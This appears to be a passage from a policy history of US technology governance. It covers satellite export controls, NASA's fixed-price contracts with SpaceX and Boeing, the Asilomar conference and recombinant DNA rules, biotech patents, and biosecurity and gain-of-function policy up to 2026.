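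Hoffner (2020) argues in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that the revenue figures are also misleading. Satellite makers record revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order. Much of the revenue from 1996 to 1998 therefore came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when most of them were already on the Munitions List. The fall after 1999 also coincided with the dot-com crash, which bankrupted satellite operators such as Iridium and Globalstar. According to Kan, commercial launches worldwide fell from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001. The American share was back near its old level by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, while the strict rules were still in force.

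The recovery is Hoffner's best evidence that the controls did not do lasting damage. The argument about delays is weaker, because the delays could also support the opposite conclusion. Many of the satellites launched between 2002 and 2005 were probably ordered just after the law changed, when the controls should have begun to hurt. The earlier controls were also milder, since presidents could relax them. The law probably cost American companies some sales, but the available figures are not enough to separate its effect from that of the crash.

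### "ITAR-free" satellites

European manufacturers could escape the American rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), by building satellites without any parts on the Munitions List. The French company Alcatel Space began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002. Their main attraction was that customers could launch them on Chinese rockets, and the first went up in April 2005.

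Advocates of reform in Washington often cited these satellites, but few were ever built. The most successful model, the Spacebus 4000, was not in fact ITAR-free. A State Department investigation found that American suppliers had sold parts for it without the necessary licences. By 2013 the manufacturer, since renamed Thales Alenia Space, had abandoned the line.

The rules did more damage to the trade in parts. Leung reports that a German manufacturer, DaimlerChrysler Aerospace, decided to drop its American subcontractors. In the bureau's later survey, 257 organisations said that export controls had encouraged foreign customers to avoid American space products or design their systems to work without them. These customers might still buy an American satellite later, but the small American companies that sold them valves or circuit boards have lost the business.

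By 2012 the Defense and State Departments wanted the law changed. They reported that most communications satellites, and some that photograph the earth, contained nothing critical to American military superiority. Foreign companies sold equivalents, so strict controls mainly led customers to buy elsewhere, and Washington learned less about what other countries were building. The departments still wanted Commerce Department licensing to continue, because a country new to space could use the technology for basic military communications or to jam other satellites.

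Congress gave the president back his authority in January 2013. In May 2014 the government published rules moving most commercial satellites and their parts to the Commerce list, and the change for satellites took effect that November. But the 2013 law also prohibited exports of these items to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism, according to *Space Export Controls Update* (Wolf 2014). Under this ban, even a foreign satellite with a minor American part could not go to China. Hoffner thinks the ban was a concession that made the reform politically possible.

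Leung treats the satellite dispute as a victory for the state over industry, which was true in 1999. The result in 2014 was closer to a bargain, in which companies got easier trade with friendly countries and gave up the Chinese launches that had started the dispute.

### Paying for milestones

For most of its history, NASA bought new spacecraft on cost-plus contracts, under which it repaid the contractor's costs and added a fee. This makes sense for a project like the first lunar lander, which no company could have priced in advance, but it gives the contractor little reason to save money, and taxpayers pay for any overruns.

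In 2006 NASA tried a different method for delivering cargo to the International Space Station. Its Commercial Orbital Transportation Services programme paid companies fixed amounts only when they reached agreed milestones, such as passing a design review or completing a test flight. Each company had to fund the rest of the development itself and pay for any overrun, but it owned the resulting vehicle and could sell flights to other customers.

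One of the companies NASA chose was SpaceX, which Elon Musk had founded in 2002. In 2004 NASA had given Kistler Aerospace a $234 million award without competition, and SpaceX complained to the Government Accountability Office. Leung reports that NASA withdrew the award after the office warned that SpaceX would probably win. In 2006 NASA chose Kistler's successor as its other partner, but that company failed to raise enough private money. NASA ended the agreement in 2007 and gave the remaining funds to Orbital Sciences. NASA lost fairly little money because it had paid only for completed milestones.

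NASA paid SpaceX about $396 million under the programme, towards the Falcon 9 rocket and the Dragon cargo capsule. At the end of 2008 it gave the company a $1.6 billion contract for 12 deliveries. Leung credits NASA's cargo programme with keeping the company stable in these years. SpaceX took real risks as a private company, but it had a government customer waiting for the product.

In 2011 NASA estimated that Falcon 9 would have cost about $4 billion to develop by NASA's traditional method, or about $1.7 billion if the agency had managed the work more commercially. SpaceX reported spending about $300 million on Falcon 9, after spending $90 million on its smaller Falcon 1.

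The contract does not explain the whole cost gap. NASA's cost model was based on earlier programmes run by other companies, whereas SpaceX had a small workforce and made many parts itself. SpaceX had also learned from Falcon 1 and could use decades of NASA research. The $300 million covered only the first version of the rocket, not the later work to make it reusable.

NASA's programme for carrying astronauts better illustrates what fixed prices can do. Leung puts its awards for commercial crew work at more than $8.2 billion. The largest, in 2014, were worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. SpaceX first carried astronauts in 2020. Boeing's capsule first did so in 2024, but it developed such serious faults that NASA sent it home empty and brought the two astronauts back in a SpaceX capsule. Boeing lost more than $2 billion on the project. The fixed price spared taxpayers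 most of that loss, but NASA still lacked the second dependable supplier it had paid for.

### Who depends on whom?

The armed forces relied on commercial space companies long before SpaceX became important. Their use of commercial satellites for communications grew more than sixfold with the Iraq War of 2003. By 2019, according to Leung, commercial satellites carried about 80 percent of American military communications and imagery, and the Defense Department was the industry's largest customer.

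With the rise of SpaceX, more of this business went to one company. In 2024 SpaceX carried out more than four-fifths of American orbital launches. That share exaggerates the government's dependence on the company, since most of the flights carried satellites for SpaceX's own internet service, Starlink. Military launch contracts are a better guide. In April 2025 the Space Force announced plans for 54 of its most demanding missions over several years. It planned to give 28 to SpaceX, for about $5.9 billion, 19 to United Launch Alliance (a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin) and seven to Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin. The Pentagon also buys Starlink service, including for Ukraine, and a military version called Starshield.

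In June 2025 President Trump and Musk fell out over a budget bill. Trump wrote that cancelling Musk's government contracts would be the easiest way to save billions of dollars. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the space station. He withdrew the threat within hours, and SpaceX flew another crew for NASA that August.

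Each side would have suffered if the other had carried out its threat, but not equally quickly. NASA could not have replaced Dragon for years, except by buying seats from Russia. SpaceX would have lost important contracts, but Musk had said earlier that week that NASA would provide only about $1.1 billion of the company's expected $15.5 billion revenue in 2025. That figure excludes military contracts, so it understates the government's importance as a customer, but it suggests that NASA had less financial leverage over SpaceX than in 2008, when one cargo contract could secure the company's future. SpaceX still needed FAA licences for its commercial launches and the Federal Communications Commission's permission to use Starlink's radio frequencies.

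## Who made the rules for genetic engineering?

The federal government funded genetic engineering, as it had aerospace, but it did so through research grants, and the biologists who received them chose most of their own experiments. In the 1970s they began to worry about some of those experiments and drafted the first safety rules themselves. The government enforced these rules mainly through its grants, but it did more to shape the industry through patent law.

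### Grants with few strings

Recombinant DNA became possible about twenty years after James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. By then biologists had found enzymes that cut DNA at particular points. One of these, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so DNA from one organism readily joins DNA from another if the same enzyme has cut both. To copy a gene, a researcher joins it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and puts the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the gene each time it divides, and may also make the protein the gene encodes.

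In 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), copied genes for antibiotic resistance in bacteria. John Morrow, a Stanford graduate student, then worked with them to copy toad DNA in bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the idea of using gene cloning commercially to a 1969 thesis proposal by another Stanford student, Peter Lobban, who wanted bacteria to manufacture human hormones.

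Before the Second World War, many academics suspected that taking government money would mean giving up their freedom. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, this fear proved groundless. The NIH gave most of its money to individual scientists on the advice of other scientists, and basic research grew fastest. Some grants went to laboratories in Paris. Donald Fredrickson directed the NIH when it issued its rules for genetic engineering, so he had a stake in this account, but the grants were certainly looser than a contract for a jet tanker.

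### A voluntary pause

Researchers in the field were the first to raise concerns about genetic engineering. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student, planned to copy the virus's genes in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Millions of people had received SV40 in contaminated polio vaccine, with no sign of extra cancers, but nobody knew what a gut bacterium carrying the virus's genes might do. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

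Cohen and Boyer's results made the problem more general. When Boyer described them at a conference in June 1973, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study, and the academy's president turned to Berg. Other laboratories were already asking for plasmids, and some, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, wanted to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

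In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the director of the NIH to appoint a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting in early 1975. Researchers grumbled, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that all of them observed the pause.

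### Three and a half days at Asilomar

About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, on 24 February 1975. About 90 were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. Berg had decided whom to invite himself. Companies and government agencies also sent people (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). A few lawyers came to speak, and 16 journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

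The list left out most other people the technology might affect. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own and that the pause should continue until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. Leung adds that the agenda covered neither the ethics of genetic engineering nor its possible use in weapons. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the opening session that if those present could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

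On the third evening, however, Alexander Capron, a law professor, warned the scientists that the public would insist on being involved, in practice through government and the law. Roger Dworkin, another law professor, explained how an injured laboratory worker might sue, and suggested that the secretary of labor might claim authority over the research. Fredrickson believes that these talks frightened the scientists into uniting. The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement for the final morning.

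The central principle of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) was that precautions should match the estimated risk of the experiment. The final version set out four levels of precaution.

| Level of risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, disinfection, no food or smoking |
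| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates spray, no sucking liquids into a tube by mouth |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from animal viruses or mammals in bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the room, weakened bacteria |
| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of all waste and exhaust air |

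Some experiments were too dangerous for any of these levels, including copying DNA from highly infectious organisms and growing more than ten litres of a culture that might make something harmful.

The conference's main technical idea was to use weakened bacteria. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, urged his colleagues to breed strains that would die outside the laboratory, so that safety would no longer depend entirely on physical barriers and careful habits. This "biological containment" also gave researchers a way to resume work, because an experiment that was unacceptable with ordinary *E. coli* might be acceptable with a weakened strain.

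Berg called the final vote hurriedly, by a show of hands just before lunch, and only four or five people opposed the statement. One was Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the pause to end without such detailed restrictions. Joshua Lederberg had worried that recommendations would become legislation. Cohen objected to approving wording he had not seen. The NIH's new advisory committee first met the next day and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

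### Whom did the guidelines bind?

The NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976, with four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and three of biological containment (EK1 to EK3). EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2, researchers had to alter the strain so that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required feeding tests on animals.

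The NIH's rules were conditions of its grants, not law. The NIH paid for the great majority of American recombinant DNA research, so it could punish a university by withholding money, but a company spending its own funds had no legal duty to comply. The threat did not always work on universities either. Yi notes that scientists at UCSF broke the rules in the race to copy the gene for insulin.

Companies generally followed the guidelines anyway. Manufacturing meant growing far more than ten litres of bacteria, and several firms voluntarily submitted their plans to the NIH committee. They had practical reasons. Many founders kept their university posts, and their colleagues depended on NIH grants. A firm that ignored the accepted safety standard would also have been in a weak position if a worker fell ill and sued, as Dworkin had made clear in his talk. Openly defying the guidelines would also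 have helped those in Congress who wanted a law.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, did pass one. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory there, and in July 1976 the city council voted for a moratorium on the riskier experiments. It then asked a panel of local residents, who had no expertise in the field, to study the matter. The panel heard from both sides and recommended that the work go ahead with some additional safeguards. In 1977 the council required everyone doing recombinant DNA experiments in the city to follow the NIH guidelines, whoever was paying. Leung calls this the first American legislation on the subject. (The National Library of Medicine states that no federal, state or local proposal of the 1970s became law, which cannot be right.)

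Bills in Congress would have extended the rules to industry across the country, but all 16 that Leung counts in 1978 failed. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and some withdrew their earlier warnings, saying they had exaggerated the danger. Self-interest may partly explain this, but the evidence had also changed. In 1977 specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ, whatever genes it received. The argument for urgent legislation had rested on that possibility. By the 1980s the federal government favored deregulation and saw biotechnology as an industry worth promoting, so the bills did not come back.

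### Restraint or self-protection?

People still disagree about what happened at Asilomar. At an anniversary meeting there in February 2025, the historian Luis Campos described three competing versions, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. In the first, the conference was a model of ethical self-government. In the second, it disrupted good research for no reason. In the third, an elite used it to escape outside regulation.

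Defenders can point out that the pause held, that it lasted only about seven months, and that the restrictions loosened as knowledge improved. The NIH made no substantial changes until the end of 1978, so the scientists did not drop the rules once attention moved on. The absence of any disaster is weaker evidence, because the precautions may have prevented very little if the risks were as small as most biologists now think. Watson said roughly the same at the time. But nobody could have been sure in 1975 that the risks were small, and researchers needed to do some of the experiments to find out.

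The critics' complaint about the agenda is harder to answer. Susan Wright, a historian of the controversy, argues that the organisers had to leave out military, industrial and medical uses because the conference was meant to support a decision already made, that the NIH would run a voluntary system. *spineless again*, a post by Biosafety Now, which campaigns for stricter controls, quotes her argument. The timing fits her account, since the NIH committee already existed and was ready to meet the day after the conference, but it does not establish the motive. Berg and his colleagues had asked for that committee, and might have kept to laboratory safety because it was what they knew.

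Commercial use was already a real prospect. In November 1974, while the pause was still in force, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique. Yi found that Berg knew about the university's plans before the conference. One participant later complained that Asilomar "did little or nothing" about the effect of big business on universities.

Leung reports that the scientists hoped Asilomar would forestall legislation. At first the publicity had the opposite effect, because it alerted Cambridge and Congress to a subject that few politicians had heard of. In the longer run, the guidelines gave opponents of a law an alternative to offer. *Taking responsibility*, an article published for the anniversary, argues that this kind of self-regulation can protect scientists' independence for a while but eventually makes the public distrust them.

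The Cambridge case suggests that a wider discussion need not have stopped the research. A panel of ordinary residents reached much the same conclusion as the biologists, although Cambridge is only one city and has two great universities. At the anniversary, some scientists also favoured broader participation. Imperiale, a biologist interviewed by Michigan Public (2025), said that researchers alone should not decide how science proceeds. He added that the work could be kept under some control in 1975 because very few people could do it, whereas the tools are now cheap and widespread. The organisers of the 2025 meeting invited about 300 people and, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*, put pathogen research, biological weapons and the release of engineered organisms on the programme.

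"Self-regulation" only partly describes the system. Scientists wrote the rules, but the NIH's control of funding made them effective, and that control was about to matter less as private investors arrived.

### Patents make an industry

Two decisions in 1980 made biotechnology much more attractive to investors. The first was the Supreme Court's ruling in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* on 16 June. Ananda Chakrabarty, a scientist at General Electric, had created a bacterium that could break down several components of crude oil. The Patent Office rejected his claim to the organism itself because it was alive. The court ruled five to four that he could patent it because he had made something that did not exist in nature. Opponents had warned of the dangers of genetic engineering, but the majority replied that those concerns were for Congress to address. Chakrabarty had moved natural plasmids between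 bacteria without using recombinant DNA, but investors could see that the ruling also covered organisms made with it.

The other decision was the Bayh-Dole Act, passed in December. It let universities and small businesses own inventions they made with federal money and license them to companies. Until then, the agency that funded the research usually owned the patent unless it agreed otherwise. Leung reports that the number of biotechnology patents granted each year rose from 1,831 in 1982 to 4,864 in 1993. Some of this growth would have happened without the Act, because the science was advancing quickly.

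Stanford obtained the field's most important university patent, on recombinant DNA, without relying on Bayh-Dole. It already had an agreement with the government that allowed it to claim inventions from NIH-funded work, and in 1978 the NIH confirmed that this covered recombinant DNA, provided that companies using the patent followed the safety guidelines. Stanford had argued that a patent would help control how people used the technique. The patent was a clever way to reach firms that took no grants, but it was not issued until December 1980, when fear of the technique was already fading.

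Stanford offered a licence to any company that wanted one. The standard terms were $10,000 to sign and at least $10,000 a year, plus royalties that were usually 1 percent of sales or less. Academic researchers paid nothing. For most companies, paying these fees was cheaper than challenging the patent in court. Several hundred signed up, and by the time the patents expired in 1997, the licences had earned about $255 million for Stanford and the University of California. Unlike the holders of the early aircraft patents, the owners chose the low price themselves, and they made their money by selling many licences.

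The patent named only Cohen and Boyer as inventors. Morrow had done the toad experiment with them, and Mertz had helped show how EcoRI made DNA easy to join, but neither received a share of the patent. Yi also points out that the pause made it harder to settle who had invented what, because Mertz had given up an experiment that others later carried out in a different form.

In 1976, before the patent was granted, Boyer founded Genentech with Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist. The company's scientists and their academic partners used bacteria to make a hormone called somatostatin in 1977 and human insulin the following year. They assembled both genes chemically instead of copying them from human cells. This also had a regulatory advantage, because the NIH guidelines required much stricter containment for natural human genes. The drug company Eli Lilly began selling the insulin in 1982,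 after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it. Until then, people with diabetes had depended on insulin from pigs and cattle.

By 1980 investors had already put $600 million into small genetic engineering firms, according to Leung. In 1981 Cetus, one of the first of these firms, raised $108 million by selling shares to the public. Large companies also invested about $250 million directly in academic biology in 1981 and 1982, because they needed expertise that was still mostly in universities. By the late 1980s, 31 percent of the biology faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had ties to industry.

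Many academics disliked the effect of industry funding on their colleagues. Leung cites a survey of university biotechnology researchers in which 68 percent of those without industry funding, and even 44 percent of those with it, thought that such ties undermined the free exchange of ideas. In a later survey, 56 percent of companies said that university research they had supported produced information that was kept secret.

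### Old laws for new products

By the mid-1980s companies wanted to use engineered organisms outdoors, which the Asilomar rules were never meant to cover. In 1984 a federal judge blocked a University of California field test of bacteria designed to protect crops from frost, because the NIH had approved it without properly studying the environmental effects. His order did not apply to private companies, which did not need the NIH's approval.

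The White House responded in June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, without asking Congress for a new law. Its premise was that a product's risk depends on what it is and how people use it, not on whether it was genetically engineered, so existing agencies could each regulate the kinds of products they already knew. The FDA kept food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture took crops that might act as plant pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency took pesticides and most other engineered microbes.

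The framework gave companies familiar regulators and spared them a special licence for every use of recombinant DNA. It also put commercial products under binding rules, which the NIH could not do. But some products did not fit the agencies' existing rules well. The FDA had to review a fast-growing salmon as if its added gene were a veterinary drug, and a crop could avoid the Agriculture Department's review if its makers had used no material from a plant pest. Fredrickson reports that by 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency was refusing to attend the committee meant to coordinate the agencies. The framework has nonetheless survived, and the White House updated it in 2017.

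### Who owns the genome?

Patents on genes led to the last big dispute of the century. In 1988 Congress began paying the NIH and the Department of Energy to map and sequence human DNA. This became the Human Genome Project, an international effort that divided the genome into large, mapped segments and sequenced them piece by piece. In 1996 its scientists agreed in Bermuda to put all their sequence data in the public domain, where anyone, including companies, could use it.

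In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a manufacturer of sequencing machines announced a rival project, which became the company Celera. Venter proposed to break the whole genome into small fragments, sequence them all and use computers to put them back in order. Celera would sell early access to the data and apply for patents on the most interesting genes. It could use everything the public project released, while the public project could not use Celera's data.

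The government had been on both sides of this conflict, which Leung presents, mostly rightly, as one between researchers and firms. In 1991 the NIH applied for patents on gene fragments that Venter identified while working there, and it dropped the applications only after scientists, including Watson, protested loudly. By 2000 the presidents of the Royal Society and the National Academy of Sciences were calling for the human genome to be free to everyone.

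Competition sped up the public project, and on 26 June 2000 the two sides jointly announced draft sequences. The public scientists published a far more accurate version in 2004 and made it free. Celera had trouble selling subscriptions to information that was increasingly free elsewhere, and turned to developing drugs. The government achieved this by paying for a free alternative and, as with the safety guidelines, relying on publicly funded scientists to follow shared rules, so it did not need to forbid private ownership of the sequence. Companies and universities continued to patent individual genes until 2013, when the Supreme Court ruled that merely isolating a natural piece of DNA does not make it an invention.

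## How did security agencies come to regulate biology?

The biologists at Asilomar could leave biological weapons off their agenda partly because the United States had already given them up. It had worked on them for nearly thirty years when President Nixon announced, on 25 November 1969, that it would stop production, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. Security agencies had little to do with governing biology until 2001, when someone posted anthrax to journalists and politicians. Even after that, they seldom administered the rules themselves, because Congress and the White House set the requirements and left most of the work to health and agriculture agencies.

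### A weapon the military gave up

Nixon also backed the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins, except in types and quantities that have "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A country may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The convention has no inspectors, and even an inspector who found the culture might struggle to tell which purpose it was for.

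Leung argues that this early norm helped keep the military's interest in biotechnology small for decades. Because American policy allowed only defensive work, the Defense Department did not take the lead even in protecting the country against germs, a job that more than two dozen committees eventually shared. The young biotechnology companies had no military demand comparable to the demand for bombers.

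The norm probably deserves only part of the credit. Nixon's advisers considered germs unreliable weapons, and the United States already had nuclear ones, so it gave up little. The treaty also failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States did not restart its own biological weapons programme in response, which suggests that the commitment had some influence on American policy. But it was less willing to support enforcement, and in July 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft inspection system, partly because inspections might expose companies' trade secrets.

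### Anthrax in the post

The first anthrax letters went out a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The letters, addressed to news organisations and two senators, killed five people and injured 17. By 2008 the FBI had concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from.

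Congress acted before investigators had identified a culprit. A 1996 law already required laboratories to register before shipping certain dangerous germs and toxins, known as "select agents", but laboratories that only stored them did not have to register. The PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime for some people to possess these agents, including anyone with a serious criminal conviction and most citizens of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism. A second law, in 2002, required every laboratory holding a listed agent to register with the government. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the system, and the FBI checks the background of each person who will have access.

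These rules are much stronger than the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA because they apply regardless of who funds the work, and violators can go to prison. But they mostly control who holds listed organisms, and do much less to regulate what scientists plan to do with them or to cover new, unlisted organisms. And if the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker was an insider whom the government had trusted with anthrax for years.

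The change affected foreign scientists most. The government tightened visa checks and began tracking foreign students, and the rule on deemed exports limited what they could see once they arrived. Leung reports that visa refusals in the first half of 2003 disrupted at least 24 biodefence projects at 20 universities. Foreign applications to American graduate programmes in the life sciences fell by 24 percent between 2003 and 2004, though the new restrictions were probably not the only cause.

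Officials also tried to attach conditions to unclassified research. A survey of 20 institutions in 2003 and 2004 found 138 attempts to restrict publication or the participation of foreigners. Scientists blocked some restrictions. In 2002 they forced the withdrawal of a proposal that would have required researchers to get Defense Department approval before publishing, or even discussing, unclassified work funded by the military. Many universities turned down government money that might come with such terms.

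### A market for medicines nobody wants to use

Federal spending on biodefence rose from $685 million in 2001 to more than $8 billion in 2009. Much of the money went to research, but the government also wanted a stockpile of vaccines and drugs against anthrax, smallpox and other possible weapons. Companies could not expect to sell these vaccines and drugs to ordinary patients.

Congress approved Project BioShield in 2004 to solve this by guaranteeing a customer, and set aside $5.6 billion over ten years. The government could promise to buy a product that was still years from approval, and it paid mainly on delivery. The same law let the FDA authorise unapproved medicines in an emergency, a power that became important in 2020.

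The guarantee worked badly for small firms because they needed money long before they had anything to deliver. The biggest early contract, worth $877.5 million, went to VaxGen for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen had trouble developing the vaccine, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006. That year Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays for development as well as the finished product. By 2014, according to Leung, this combination had added 12 products to the stockpile.

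Many biotechnology firms still stayed away from biodefence work. One executive told Congress in 2005 that a biodefence drug cost more than $150 million and took four to six years to develop, while the government would not say clearly what it intended to buy. The profits were also unattractive, with Leung citing an average return of 28 percent for successful biotechnology companies in 2002, against 9.6 percent for large defence contractors. That comparison leaves out the biotechnology companies that failed, but investors were hoping to own one of the successful ones. Because biotechnology firms had better customers elsewhere, the government had far less power over them than it had had over aircraft makers in the 1950s.

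### Who decides what scientists may publish?

In 2003 leading journals agreed to screen manuscripts for results that might help an attacker. In 2004 a National Academies committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink proposed an expert board to advise on such work, and the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2005. The board gave such work its official name, "dual-use research of concern", meaning research whose results others could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The board could only make recommendations. When officials raised concerns about a paper on the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, the editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, replied that they "can't order the non-publication of a paper" unless they classify it.

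The board's hardest case came in 2011, after two NIH-funded research groups submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. The board advised the journals to publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the work. Many scientists objected, some because they considered this censorship and others because health officials watching for a pandemic might need the information. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised versions and recommended publishing both, though it was divided over one.

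Unlike the American board, the Dutch government could use export controls. One of the groups worked in Rotterdam, and Dutch officials insisted that it needed an export licence to send its manuscript abroad. The lead scientist applied under protest and got the licence.

The dispute showed that little could be done about a study once it was finished, so the federal government began overseeing research at earlier stages. A March 2012 policy required federal agencies to check the projects they funded for dual-use risks, and a 2014 policy gave universities similar duties. Both policies covered a list of 15 agents and seven kinds of experiment.

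### From a pause to a ban

In October 2014, after safety failures at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for certain "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that could make a germ more harmful or help it spread. The pause applied to influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The NIH lifted it in December 2017, although Leung, writing in 2019, describes it as still in force. The health department replaced the pause with a special review, which its officials had to complete before funding any project likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic virus. Only a handful of projects went through this review.

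The Covid-19 pandemic then turned a specialist argument into a partisan one. Some politicians and scientists suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, that had received some NIH money through an American non-profit. Whether it did remains unresolved. In May 2024 the Biden administration merged the existing policies into one and extended it to many more pathogens, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy within 120 days.

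The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, took more than 14 months to appear. It replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier ones that policy had absorbed. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, making it spread more easily and recreating one that has died out. The policy has no fixed list of germs. It also bars federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern".

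Researchers applying for a grant must state in writing whether their project might fall under the definition. If it might, a panel at their own institution weighs the risks and benefits, and a single federal review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. Defence, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies can contribute information to that review. If an experiment unexpectedly appears to meet the definition, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that violate the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Compliance is also to become a condition of payment under the law against defrauding the government, so a false statement could lead to a lawsuit.

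In the NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) welcomes the ban but points out that most of the seven categories had already appeared in the Fink committee's 2004 report. Critics quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the policy will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Even some scientists who want tighter rules find the wording too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

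The complaint about vagueness looks justified. Whether an experiment is forbidden depends on whether it "could" seriously harm society. According to a footnote, reviewers should also weigh possible medical benefits against that harm, so two sensible panels could easily disagree. A scientist who risks a five-year ban may decide not to run a useful vaccine study. A fixed list would be clearer, but it would miss anything new, which was the main weakness of the older policies.

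The new system was not fully running by late November 2026. Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their panels. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the reviews are in place.

### The laboratories outside the rules

Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, nearly all these policies have little hold on anyone who doesn't take federal money.

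In 2017 the biotechnology company Tonix announced that it had paid for the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, as part of work on a safer vaccine. Critics worried that this made it easier to bring back smallpox. Leung notes that horsepox was not on the list of controlled agents and that, even if it had been, the American review would not have applied to a privately funded project. The work also took place at a Canadian university, so a stricter American law might not have stopped it.

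The 2026 policy closes the first loophole, because recreating an extinct agent is now one of the seven outcomes. It narrows the second by requiring any institution that receives federal life-science money to check all its projects, including privately funded ones, and report risky ones each year. But a company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, and is warned that refusing may harm its chances of future grants and contracts. The U.S. Government concedes in a footnote that stopping such research everywhere would need a new law. The policy also largely exempts work done purely on computers, including the design of new organisms, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. However, the White House plans a group to monitor the use of AI in biology.

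The select-agent rules, export controls and the criminal ban on biological weapons apply to everyone, including private laboratories. But these laws mainly cover particular organisms, exports and hostile intentions, so a company with good intentions can still pursue a risky idea that none of them covers.

### The military as investor

While the federal government tightened its rules on dangerous research, the Defense Department was investing more in biology, partly to protect troops from diseases that had no vaccine. Leung reports that in 2014 the department, including DARPA, provided two-thirds of the $200 million that federal agencies invested in synthetic biology, which applies engineering methods to living things.

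DARPA's best-known bet was on messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. A vaccine made from it causes the body's cells to produce a harmless piece of a virus, so developers can target a new disease by changing the instructions. DARPA awarded $33 million to a group including the German company CureVac in 2011 and up to $25 million to Moderna, a young American company, in 2013. Neither company had a product on the market at the time. Moderna went on to make one of the main Covid-19 vaccines, while CureVac abandoned its first after it performed poorly in trials.

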